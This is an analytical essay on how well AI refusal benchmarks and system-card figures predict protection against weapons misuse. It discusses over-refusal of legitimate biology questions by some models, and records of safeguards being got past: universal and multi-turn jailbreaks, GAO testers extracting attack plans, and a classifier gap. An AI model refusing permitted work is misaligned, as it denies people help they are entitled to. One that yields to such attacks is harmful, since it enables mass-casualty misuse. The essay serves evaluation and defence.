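But a harm can be universally condemned without being catastrophic. Almost everyone condemns encouraging a teenager to self-harm, and it belongs in a safety test, but a model's refusal to do it is not evidence that the model will refuse to help with pathogens. The index still adds these subjects together, so the arithmetic of Models A and B still applies, although the non-catastrophic prompts are more serious. "No legitimate use" is also too strong for hacking, since OpenAI deliberately lets vetted defenders build exploits with Astra.

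Combining refusals and compliance in one score also hides the difference between a stricter model and a more useful one. Under the same invented weights, a model that refused 96 percent of harmful requests and answered only 78 percent of harmless ones would score 90 as well.

Real tests produce near-ties like this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave several models the same set of harmful and harmless items and asked which they would flag for a content moderator. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was right 86.4 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 85.6 percent. Qwen missed 8.7 percent of the harmful items and GPT-5.4-mini missed 19.4 percent, but GPT-5.4-mini made up for it with fewer false alarms. The test concerns moderation, not refusal, but a single refusal score averages the two kinds of error in the same way.

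Artificial Analysis also tests closed and downloadable models differently, to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. It reaches closed models through their developers' own services, where safeguards outside the model may operate, and runs downloadable models itself without any safety classifiers. This setup is realistic, but a closed model could score higher because of better training or a better filter, and the index alone does not distinguish between them.

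Averaging over kinds of attack raises a similar difficulty. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with whole conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently, and Conley and Chang concluded that a single-prompt success rate alone may not be enough to base security decisions on.

### How often and how bad

Each of these totals depends on how many prompts of each kind someone chose to write. Yu and colleagues proposed weighting each kind by its frequency in real traffic instead. For Claude 3 Haiku, they took those frequencies from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

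Their results for sexual content and for violence and extremism fit their formula only if the two prevalences are swapped. Swapping them gives about 1.2 unrefused requests per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 11.5 for violence and extremism, instead of the 9 and 1.5 that the printed prevalences give. Either way, the most exposed category is roughly a thousand times more exposed than self-harm.

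Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has 59 percent of use and Claude 3 percent, which led to a rough estimate that OpenAI's model carries about 14 times the potential harm. Popularity matters to a health official deciding which company to call first, but not to someone comparing the models' safeguards.

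Weighting failures by frequency can be very misleading about weapons risk. Suppose that every million messages include 10,000 ordinary harmful requests and one weapons request. Model A fails on 2 percent of the ordinary requests and 40 percent of the weapons requests, for an average of 200.4 failures per million messages. Model B fails on none of the ordinary requests but 70 percent of the weapons requests, for an average of 0.7. By frequency, B looks almost 300 times safer, even though it is more likely to fail on a weapons request.

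Severity, by contrast, favors Model A. Model A has 200 more ordinary failures but 0.3 fewer weapons failures, so it does less total harm if a weapons failure is more than about 667 times as bad as an ordinary one. On the original test, the threshold was 1.3. The comparison therefore depends on whether the average weapons failure is more than about 667 times as bad as the average failure over a slur or a scam.

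That depends on how much uplift each answer gives, so severity is a property of the individual answer, not its topic. A benchmark that gives every weapons prompt the same large weight would overstate some failures and understate others.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to build this distinction into HarmBench. Some of their items supply detailed background material and ask the model to reason from it, which a search engine cannot easily do. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 such items and 20 items from each of two older datasets. The searches found answers for half or slightly more of the older items and for none of the new ones. Models failed considerably more often on the items with background material. The overall rate averages these failures with failures on requests that Google could have answered.

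The frequency of the most dangerous requests is also hard to measure. If a million sampled conversations contain no request for help with a biological weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. Such a sample also describes ordinary users, while someone serious about an attack may rephrase a request hundreds of times until the model answers.

Measuring severity also requires a unit, and the choice of unit can reintroduce brand safety. Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures on HarmBench would cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year. They multiplied the 0.6 percent failure rate by the share of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and the average damages. The method is clear, and every factor has a source or a stated approximation, but the result is the company's legal bill. For weapons, there would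 be almost no lawsuits to work from, so the method would put the cost of a catastrophic failure close to zero.

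## Whether refusing offensive content predicts refusing weapons requests

A score that combines refusals of slurs with refusals of pathogen requests would be less misleading if models that refuse one also tended to refuse the other. Refusing offensive content would then be a rough sign that a model would also refuse to help with a weapon. Testing this would require giving many models a large set of offensive requests and a large set of weapons requests, with the same safeguards running, and comparing how the models rank on each. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain both kinds of request, but they group weapons with drugs and have few prompts on either. The HarmBench results for Mistral-Large are weak evidence against a link, since two versions with different overall rates did equally well on chemical and biological items.

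The evidence on weapons improved greatly in July 2026, when researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a refusal test covering only biology.

### What BioTIER measures

For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen specialists with PhDs in fields such as virology to write 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the test only if the reviewers agreed on it. The prompts fall into three tiers.

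| Tier | Prompts | Subject | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | the narrow, highest-risk topics, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | risky but legitimate research, such as general methods of engineering viruses | refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | ordinary biology, plus harmless questions that sit close to dangerous topics | answer |

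A model's BioTIER-refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it refuses, and its BioTIER-permit score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. The specialists varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not score well by reacting to alarming words. OpenAI had found that its own older models did this.

Marshall and colleagues ran 52 models from ten developers ten times on every prompt, collecting about 280,000 responses. If the developer's service reported blocking a request, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the response contained the substance the user had asked for. A real answer counted as a failure even if it came with warnings or stopped halfway, while a vague reply counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96 percent of the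 time.

Every prompt in the test is a single question in English with no jailbreak, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would help anyone. A low score therefore shows that a model will talk about dangerous biology, but it doesn't establish uplift.

### Large gaps between models

Correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three Claude Opus models came next, at 94 to 96 percent. The highest rate among downloadable models was 47.1 percent, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

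The gaps between one company's models are nearly as wide. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 percent of the dangerous prompts, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic concentrating its strongest biological protections on its most capable models. Anthropic presumably holds all its models to similar rules on racist jokes, so a reader could not predict from Claude's handling of those jokes whether a particular Claude model would refuse 28 or 96 percent of the dangerous prompts.

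Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions. The exceptions were mostly Anthropic's strictest models, and Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent. Of the 33 harmless prompts it usually refused, 23 came from the themes closest to dangerous material, such as the history and diplomacy of biological weapons. The rest included questions on protein engineering and stem cells.

Within biology, refusing one sort of question predicts refusing others fairly well. Stricter models tended to refuse nearly everything that laxer models refused. Marshall and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues had used on capability scores, to the models' refusal patterns. A single dimension, how readily a model refuses, accounted for 61 percent of the variation. This suggests a general tendency to refuse, at least on related subjects.

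That tendency failed badly on one theme in the highest-risk tier. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all twelve of its prompts. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, answered six of the twelve, but only eight of the other 386 dangerous prompts, or about 2 percent.

Twelve prompts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the same lapse in dozens of models. Most likely, developers' rules and training examples do not cover the theme, or developers consider it less dangerous than SecureBio's specialists do. Either way, an almost perfect record on pathogens in general did not carry over to a neighbouring topic in the same field, so there is little reason to expect a record on slurs to carry over better.

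### Grok and GPT-5.5

Grok is a useful test case because it has a reputation for offensive output. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X, and six months later users had it undress women in photographs. OpenAI's models have a reputation for being much more cautious. If refusing offensive content predicted refusing weapons requests, GPT-5.5 should have scored better than Grok on BioTIER.

In the first run, in May 2026, Grok 4.20 refused 80.2 percent of the dangerous prompts, the highest score of any model not made by Anthropic, while GPT-5.5 refused 67.2 percent. Grok also answered more than 95 percent of the harmless prompts, so it was not refusing everything.

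This is a loose comparison of only one pair of models. Grok's worst episodes involved earlier versions or its image tools, while BioTIER tested a newer text model through xAI's API. A filter outside the model may also account for some of Grok 4.20's score. Marshall and colleagues noticed that Grok 4.20 refused a rather different set of questions than models with similar totals did, though they don't explain why.

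One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a chatbot that produces offensive content must also be careless about pathogens, but it can't rule out a weaker correlation across the industry. A developer that spends almost nothing on safeguards will probably do badly at refusing both slurs and pathogen requests, and that alone would produce some correlation. The correlation would be least useful for comparing large companies that all spend heavily on safeguards but have different priorities, which is the comparison people most want to make.

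### Scores that move within weeks

On 2 July, only five to seven weeks after the first run, Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

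Grok stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but Gemini went from last to second. The share of harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Google had made Gemini much stricter on dangerous biology while hardly affecting ordinary users.

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, in the text of its replies. In July, almost all were blocks by the service around it. Google had apparently added or tightened an outer filter, which need not change how the model responds to a request for a slur.

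SecureBio has since begun to rerun the test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October and early November, when most models' results were stable and two models' results changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 percent a week later, while still refusing about 99 percent of the dangerous ones. The correct refusal rate of Grok 4.7, a successor to Grok 4.20, fell from 88.5 percent to about 80 percent, and the model answered slightly more harmless questions. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks by the service surrounding each model.

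These results weaken the case for prediction for a reason that has little to do with Grok or slurs. When much of a biology score comes from a separate filter, the company can change the score in an afternoon without changing the model. A test of offensive content mostly measures the model, so its result could stay the same. Even a biology score in a system card may not reflect the change, because it describes the safeguards at about the time of release.

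### Two scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 95.8 percent on severe prompts in OpenAI's own biology table. On BioTIER, GPT-5.5 scored 67.2 percent in May and 52.3 percent in July. The two tests differ in several ways that could produce a gap this large, so the gap alone does not show that OpenAI inflated its figure.

The biggest difference is in the prompts. OpenAI's figure covers only severe prompts, but BioTIER's total includes 149 dual-use prompts, more than a third of the set, and the two organisations may disagree about whether models should answer these. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse to give the general public detailed help with techniques such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. A company with many scientists among its customers could reasonably want its models to answer.

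This disagreement could explain nearly all of the gap, depending on how many of the prompts GPT-5.5 answered were dual-use. In May, it answered 137 of the 398 dangerous prompts, if a prompt counts as answered unless the model refused it at least seven times in ten. Twelve of the 137 belong to the theme that nearly everyone missed. If the other 125 were all dual-use, GPT-5.5 refused 237 of the 249 highest-risk prompts, or 95.2 percent, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. At the other extreme, if none of the 125 were dual-use, it refused only 45 percent of the highest-risk prompts.

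By July, the disagreement over dual-use science could no longer explain all the prompts that GPT-5.5 answered. It was answering about 190 of the 398 prompts, and only 149 were dual-use. It therefore answered at least about 41 of the highest-risk prompts and refused at most about 84 percent of that tier.

The grading rules also differed. OpenAI graded responses against its own policy, while BioTIER checked only whether they contained the requested content. An answer that OpenAI allows because it considers the information harmless or easy to find can therefore count as a failure on BioTIER.

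GPT-5.5 scored lower on BioTIER than in OpenAI's test, but outer safeguards should have narrowed that gap. OpenAI tested the model alone, and any filters running during BioTIER could only have raised its score there. Unless the model changed between the tests, the differences in prompts and grading must explain the whole gap, and perhaps slightly more if filters raised the BioTIER score.

So the 95.8 percent score can be reported honestly and still be a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 handles biology questions that others consider dangerous. If one developer's biology score predicts another organisation's this badly, a hate speech score is unlikely to predict how a model handles dangerous biology questions.

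### Safeguards that vary by subject

Besides comparing refusal rates on plain questions, testers can measure how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards on each subject. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, how well safeguards work can vary hugely with the provider, the type of harmful request, and whether anyone can download the model.

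Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the better-defended model's safeguards against biological misuse. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade body techUK, also reports the institute's finding that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards, so a reader can't infer protection from general ability either.

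*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a contributor to the institute's report, gives the most direct comparison between types of harmful request. It put the time needed to defeat one model's safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

People often post screenshots of a chatbot being offensive within hours of its launch. If the developer has put dedicated work into biology, these screenshots don't show that its claims about biological weapons are worthless, because the user may have beaten only the weaker defence. Erotica is also less useful as an early warning, since a trick that produces a forbidden story in ten minutes is little evidence about a defence that takes hours to defeat.

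A test of offensive content can also overstate a model's protection against weapons requests. If a developer trained its chatbot to be polite but took no specific precautions about biology, the chatbot would do very well on such a test, and the weakness would show only when someone asked about pathogens.

### Whether tests of refusal agree with each other

If refusal were a single trait, any two good tests of it would rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked 53 models alike. They started with 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable, leaving 48.

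Tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed well, even across groups. Refusal tests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, often agreed weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since refusal may consist of several things. Bad tests could not support an inference from one kind of refusal to another, and if refusal has several parts, each part needs its own test. The study also did not separate weapons prompts from offensive ones, so its result is only indirect evidence on whether refusing one predicts refusing the other.

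Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, and others let the model write freely and have another model judge the result. The researchers found that whether two benchmarks both used a model as judge predicted how similarly they ranked the 53 models far better than whether they were described as measuring the same thing. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, away from the free-response refusal tests. This held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another model. Scores on slurs and scores on weapons could therefore rise together in a future study because a model judged both.

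Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for answering harmless ones had an average correlation of −0.42. A refusal score therefore partly measures a model's general tendency to refuse. This tendency could also make refusing slurs appear to predict refusing weapons requests, because a model that refuses too readily will refuse both, along with many harmless questions about recipes and history. Such a model would score well on weapons tests without being any better at recognising weapons requests.

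### One internal mechanism or several

Researchers can also study the question by looking inside the models. If the same internal process produces every refusal, training a model to refuse requests for slurs might strengthen its refusals of weapons requests, as some defenders of image filters hoped in 2022.

Early work suggested that refusing offensive content predicts refusing weapons requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 openly released chat models and found that, in each, one internal feature largely governed whether the model refused harmful requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several features that influence refusal, some of them independent of one another. These features may not correspond to separate subjects, so the result leaves open whether refusals of slurs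 and of weapons requests share any of them.

A single mechanism would be mixed news for developers, because anything that weakened it would weaken every refusal at once.

Even if the same mechanism produces both kinds of refusal, a model that refuses offensive content might still answer weapons requests. A model has to recognise a request as dangerous before it can refuse it, and recognising a racist joke takes very different knowledge from recognising a risky question about a virus. The theme that most models missed on BioTIER looks like a failure of recognition, since the same models refused many other biology questions. The research on refusal mechanisms also covers only the model itself, while much of the protection in the strongest commercial products is outside the model.

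### Fable 5's biology filters

Critics most like to cite silly-looking refusals as evidence of brand safety, because a chatbot that won't discuss something harmless seems to be protecting its maker from bad publicity. This inference can fail too, as it does with Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers around it. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the system passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

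Anthropic gave two reasons. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift in biology, and it could not yet reliably tell dangerous requests from innocent ones, which can look very much alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking such work can stop a future medicine, but a classifier that allows it may let through someone who intends harm. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, but it released the model with a crude one, expecting this to frustrate legitimate users.

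Vals AI, an outside model evaluator, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harmless graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the model ranked 94th.

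In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, so Fable 5 passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to another model. Users could now ask it to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so professional biologists still could not use it for research.

Refusing to explain a blood test looks absurd and is plainly an over-refusal, but it is hard to call it a brand-safety refusal, because the explanation would not have scandalised anyone and the embarrassment came from refusing.

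Anthropic's treatment of its other models is better evidence of its motive than its own explanation. Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions itself where Fable 5 passes them on, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A company worried about how an answer would look would worry no matter which of its models gave it. When only the most capable model refuses, the company is more likely to be worried about the harm the answer could cause. Outsiders can check other companies' odd refusals the same way, by asking a weaker model from the same developer, though a weaker model may also answer because nobody trained it carefully.

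## How far refusal rates show protection against a determined attacker

GPT-6 Astra's 99.8 percent refusal rate on severe biology prompts is about as high as such rates get, but someone who wants a weapon can make repeated attempts.

### What 99.8 percent means over many attempts

Suppose an attacker's prompts resemble the ones in OpenAI's test, and each attempt is independent, so that earlier attempts make no difference to later ones. If *p* is the chance that one attempt gets an unsafe answer, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is

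1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.002, Astra's rate of unsafe answers, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one unsafe answer | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | practically zero |
| 500 | 63% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 86% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 54% |

An attacker who needs one answer will probably have it within 500 attempts. An attacker who needs ten will take about 5,000 on average.

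OpenAI's defence depends on the second case. OpenAI expects a novice to probe persistently for dual-use material, and thinks they would probably need repeated, tailored help when laboratory work goes wrong. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow the attacker down. OpenAI presents the need for repeated help as a hypothesis, which is plausible for a novice but less so for a trained scientist who lacks only one step.

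The defence also depends on how quickly the provider bans accounts. If each attempt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting the account banned, an attacker would get through 5,000 attempts on one account less than 1 percent of the time, and would lose about five accounts on the way to ten answers. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, one account would last all 5,000 attempts 61 percent of the time. Bans can matter as much as refusals here, and a refusal rate doesn't measure them. OpenAI lists several responses to a suspicious account, from extra monitoring to a ban, but says that its thresholds differ between products and will change.

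The figure of 5,000 attempts also depends on the choice of prompts. Astra refused 98.2 percent of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts for severe biology requests, and at that rate an attacker would need about 560 attempts to get ten answers. The margin of error, 96.8 to 99.5 percent, gives a range of about 310 to 2,000 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 percent of the same prompts, so about 11 attempts would be enough. An attacker on the real product would also have to get past the classifiers.

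### Why attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but real attackers learn from refusals, and a trick that has worked once will probably work again. OpenAI pays particular attention to universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It thinks some probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and it tries to make finding one slow and expensive.

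Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak, which then works half the time. Ten useful answers take another 20 attempts, or 1,020 in all instead of 5,000. After that, the attacker, or anyone given the jailbreak, can get ten more answers in about 20 attempts. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a ban per attempt, someone given the jailbreak would have a 98 percent chance of finishing before losing the account. Against such an attacker, the effort needed to find the jailbreak matters far more than the share of prompts refused. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of expert hours come closer to measuring that effort.

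Clustered failures can also help the defender. The 0.2 percent might come from a few questions that the model always answers, while it never answers the rest. An attacker would then get answers to those few on the first try, but could ask any of the others 5,000 times without success. Most models had roughly this kind of blind spot on one theme in SecureBio's BioTIER test. So a 0.2 percent failure rate could be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on whether the failures include a step essential to making a weapon.

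OpenAI has a statistic that avoids the independence assumption. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, attacker models read Astra's replies and adjust their approach. Astra passes a test of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The security company Gray Swan produced similar figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra. A biology figure in that form, covering thousands of attempts, would be much more useful than a single percentage.

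It also matters who was attacking and with what resources. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under test alone. The testers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which gave them an advantage over outsiders. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms also attacked the system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. These tests are better evidence about determined attackers than the 99.8 percent figure is, although OpenAI set the criteria.

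### Tests by a government watchdog and by Cisco

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, investigators chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

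All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO did not reveal which chatbot was which, so readers can't use its results to rank the companies.

In every case, GAO's prompts triggered refusals, content removal or account suspension, but the investigators got past these safeguards. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four chatbots refused the opening requests. A test that asked once and recorded the reply would therefore have given all four a perfect score. Brinsa also reports that one company suspended the undercover account after the testing had ended, when a ban would do little to hinder an attacker.

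OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa writes. By OpenAI's standard, 99.1 percent of the answers were acceptable, yet the test ended with a usable plan. Either the three bad answers supplied most of the important information, or the plan came largely from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in its analysis of cyberattacks, warning that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole. A per-answer rate misses this kind of harm, however strict the grader is.

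GAO's results are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because developers defend biology much more heavily than most subjects, and plans for a bomb or a grid attack require far less science. In the public summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. It did not build a device, and Brinsa notes that GAO could not verify every step. The companies have also changed their products since the spring.

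*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers at Cisco, which sells network and security products, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. That is far fewer than the thousands of attempts in OpenAI's favour. But "information about biological weapons" could mean a history lesson or a laboratory protocol, and only the protocol would be a serious failure.

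The headline of Constantin's article also cites an 88 percent attack success rate, which readers should not take as a biology result. It matches the top of the range in Cisco's broader study from May, in which Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models. Across those models, single prompts succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 percent of the time, and whole conversations between 7.89 and 88.30 percent. The success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.74 percent for single prompts and 24.68 percent for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19 and 11.16 percent. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts, so a developer can't estimate a model's conversation score by applying a fixed correction to its single-prompt score.

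Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A safeguard can evidently block people trying to contain a disease even if a persistent tester can get past it.

### Protection that refusal rates miss

Refusal tests usually leave out the classifiers around a model. Astra has a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that can block the reply. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside Astra as it writes, and the system pauses the reply for another check if those patterns look dangerous. These controls cover some requests that Astra's own training would let it answer, such as help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

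Companies also block users, and refusal rates don't capture this. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case also raises doubts about safeguards designed mainly around novices, since scientists may need far fewer than ten answers.

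Refusal rates also fail to reveal gaps in the outer layers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Anthropic's Risk Report to describe a large gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

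A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 threat actor, someone with basic training whom the classifiers are meant to stop. It also thought such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of these vendors.

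Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Sixty-two out of 133 million is a small number, and a flag doesn't prove bad intent. The check is somewhat less reassuring about a careful attacker, whose questions Sonnet 5 might also have classified as ordinary biology.

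Anthropic measures ordinary refusals with its real-time classifiers off, so its harmless response rate would have been the same whether or not those classifiers were protecting the contractors' platforms. A reader tracking that rate would have seen no sign of the problem during the eleven months.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Three months into the gap, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that some companies' protections against misuse seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always on, a concern that turned out to be warranted.

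His larger point is that companies changed their safety claims. A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, or that the model is safe despite having them. Until mid-2025, the companies made the first argument, which is easier. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and from then on their safety claims depended on their safeguards.

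Those safeguards have to stop an extremist from misusing the model through the company's own service and from obtaining its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without classifiers and easily disable its other protections. A refusal rate does not measure how well a company protects the weights from theft. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's claims about security against theft left out too many insiders, that OpenAI said nothing of substance on the subject, and that xAI's claims were very implausible.

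Stein-Perlman was less critical of the companies' safeguards against misuse through their services. He credited OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, with decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though not with a complete argument that their models were safe. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI came closest to resting its case on a refusal rate. It said that even without filters, its model answered none of the harmful requests in its tests, or 1 percent with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman replied that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose and that they might still work, but a 0 percent failure rate is weak evidence of protection if the test leaves out requests about sarin.

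Stein-Perlman wrote before the 2026 system cards, which contain much more testing of biology safeguards than was available to him. He considers misuse through a company's service a relatively small problem. He thinks a developer only has to keep its model from adding much to what people can already get from openly released, stolen or poorly guarded models, and that companies largely know how to do that. He worries more about stolen weights and about AI systems that pursue their own goals. On his view, even an excellent refusal rate is evidence about the easier part of the problem.

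### Why an answered question is not uplift

OpenAI also reports SecureBio's BioTIER results for Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. So a member of the public who asked BioTIER's dangerous questions would get an answer to about one in six. But SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied a good deal in risk. Neither the 82.9 percent nor the 99.8 percent figure measures how much closer the answers would bring anyone to a weapon.

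People disagree about how much written answers can help. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that laboratory work was the hard part. Much of the skill it takes is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and seldom write it down. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Its evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and accurate instructions that the researchers obtained from three 2024 models.

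OpenAI has a test of tacit skill, and Astra did well on it. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, substantially changed any that had been published, and planted mistakes. The model has to work out what went wrong from the failed result. Astra answered 48 percent of the 156 questions correctly, compared with 36 percent for a human expert at the 80th percentile. Counting every refusal as correct raises Astra's score to 63 percent. This weakens the argument that models have only textbook knowledge. Still, diagnosing a failed experiment on paper is different from helping a beginner succeed in the lab.

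A randomised laboratory trial could measure the difference that safeguards make. Researchers would recruit novices, assign them to groups with different tools, and give them harmless tasks that call for the same skills as dangerous work. The three most informative groups would have the internet alone, the model with its safeguards, and the model without them.

Suppose each group has 100 people, and 5 finish the work with the internet, 15 with the unprotected model and 6 with the protected one. The unprotected model adds 10 successes, and the safeguards remove 9 of them. If all three groups had 5 successes, the model would provide no measurable uplift, and it would hardly matter whether it refused 50 percent of weapons questions or 99.8 percent. If 15 people succeeded with the unprotected model and 14 with the protected one, the safeguards would be nearly useless. The model's refusal rate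 could be the same in all three cases.

Trials like this are slow and need a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 novices in each group. A smaller trial could easily miss that rise. By the time the results came in, the developer would probably have released a better model. Volunteers on a schedule may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, or work harder because they are supervised.

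### What a claim about severe misuse would need

A developer that wants to say its product would give a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon needs a good deal more than a refusal rate:

- The abilities of the model without safeguards, measured against a stated type of attacker and weapon.
- Results from people doing laboratory work, with and without the model.
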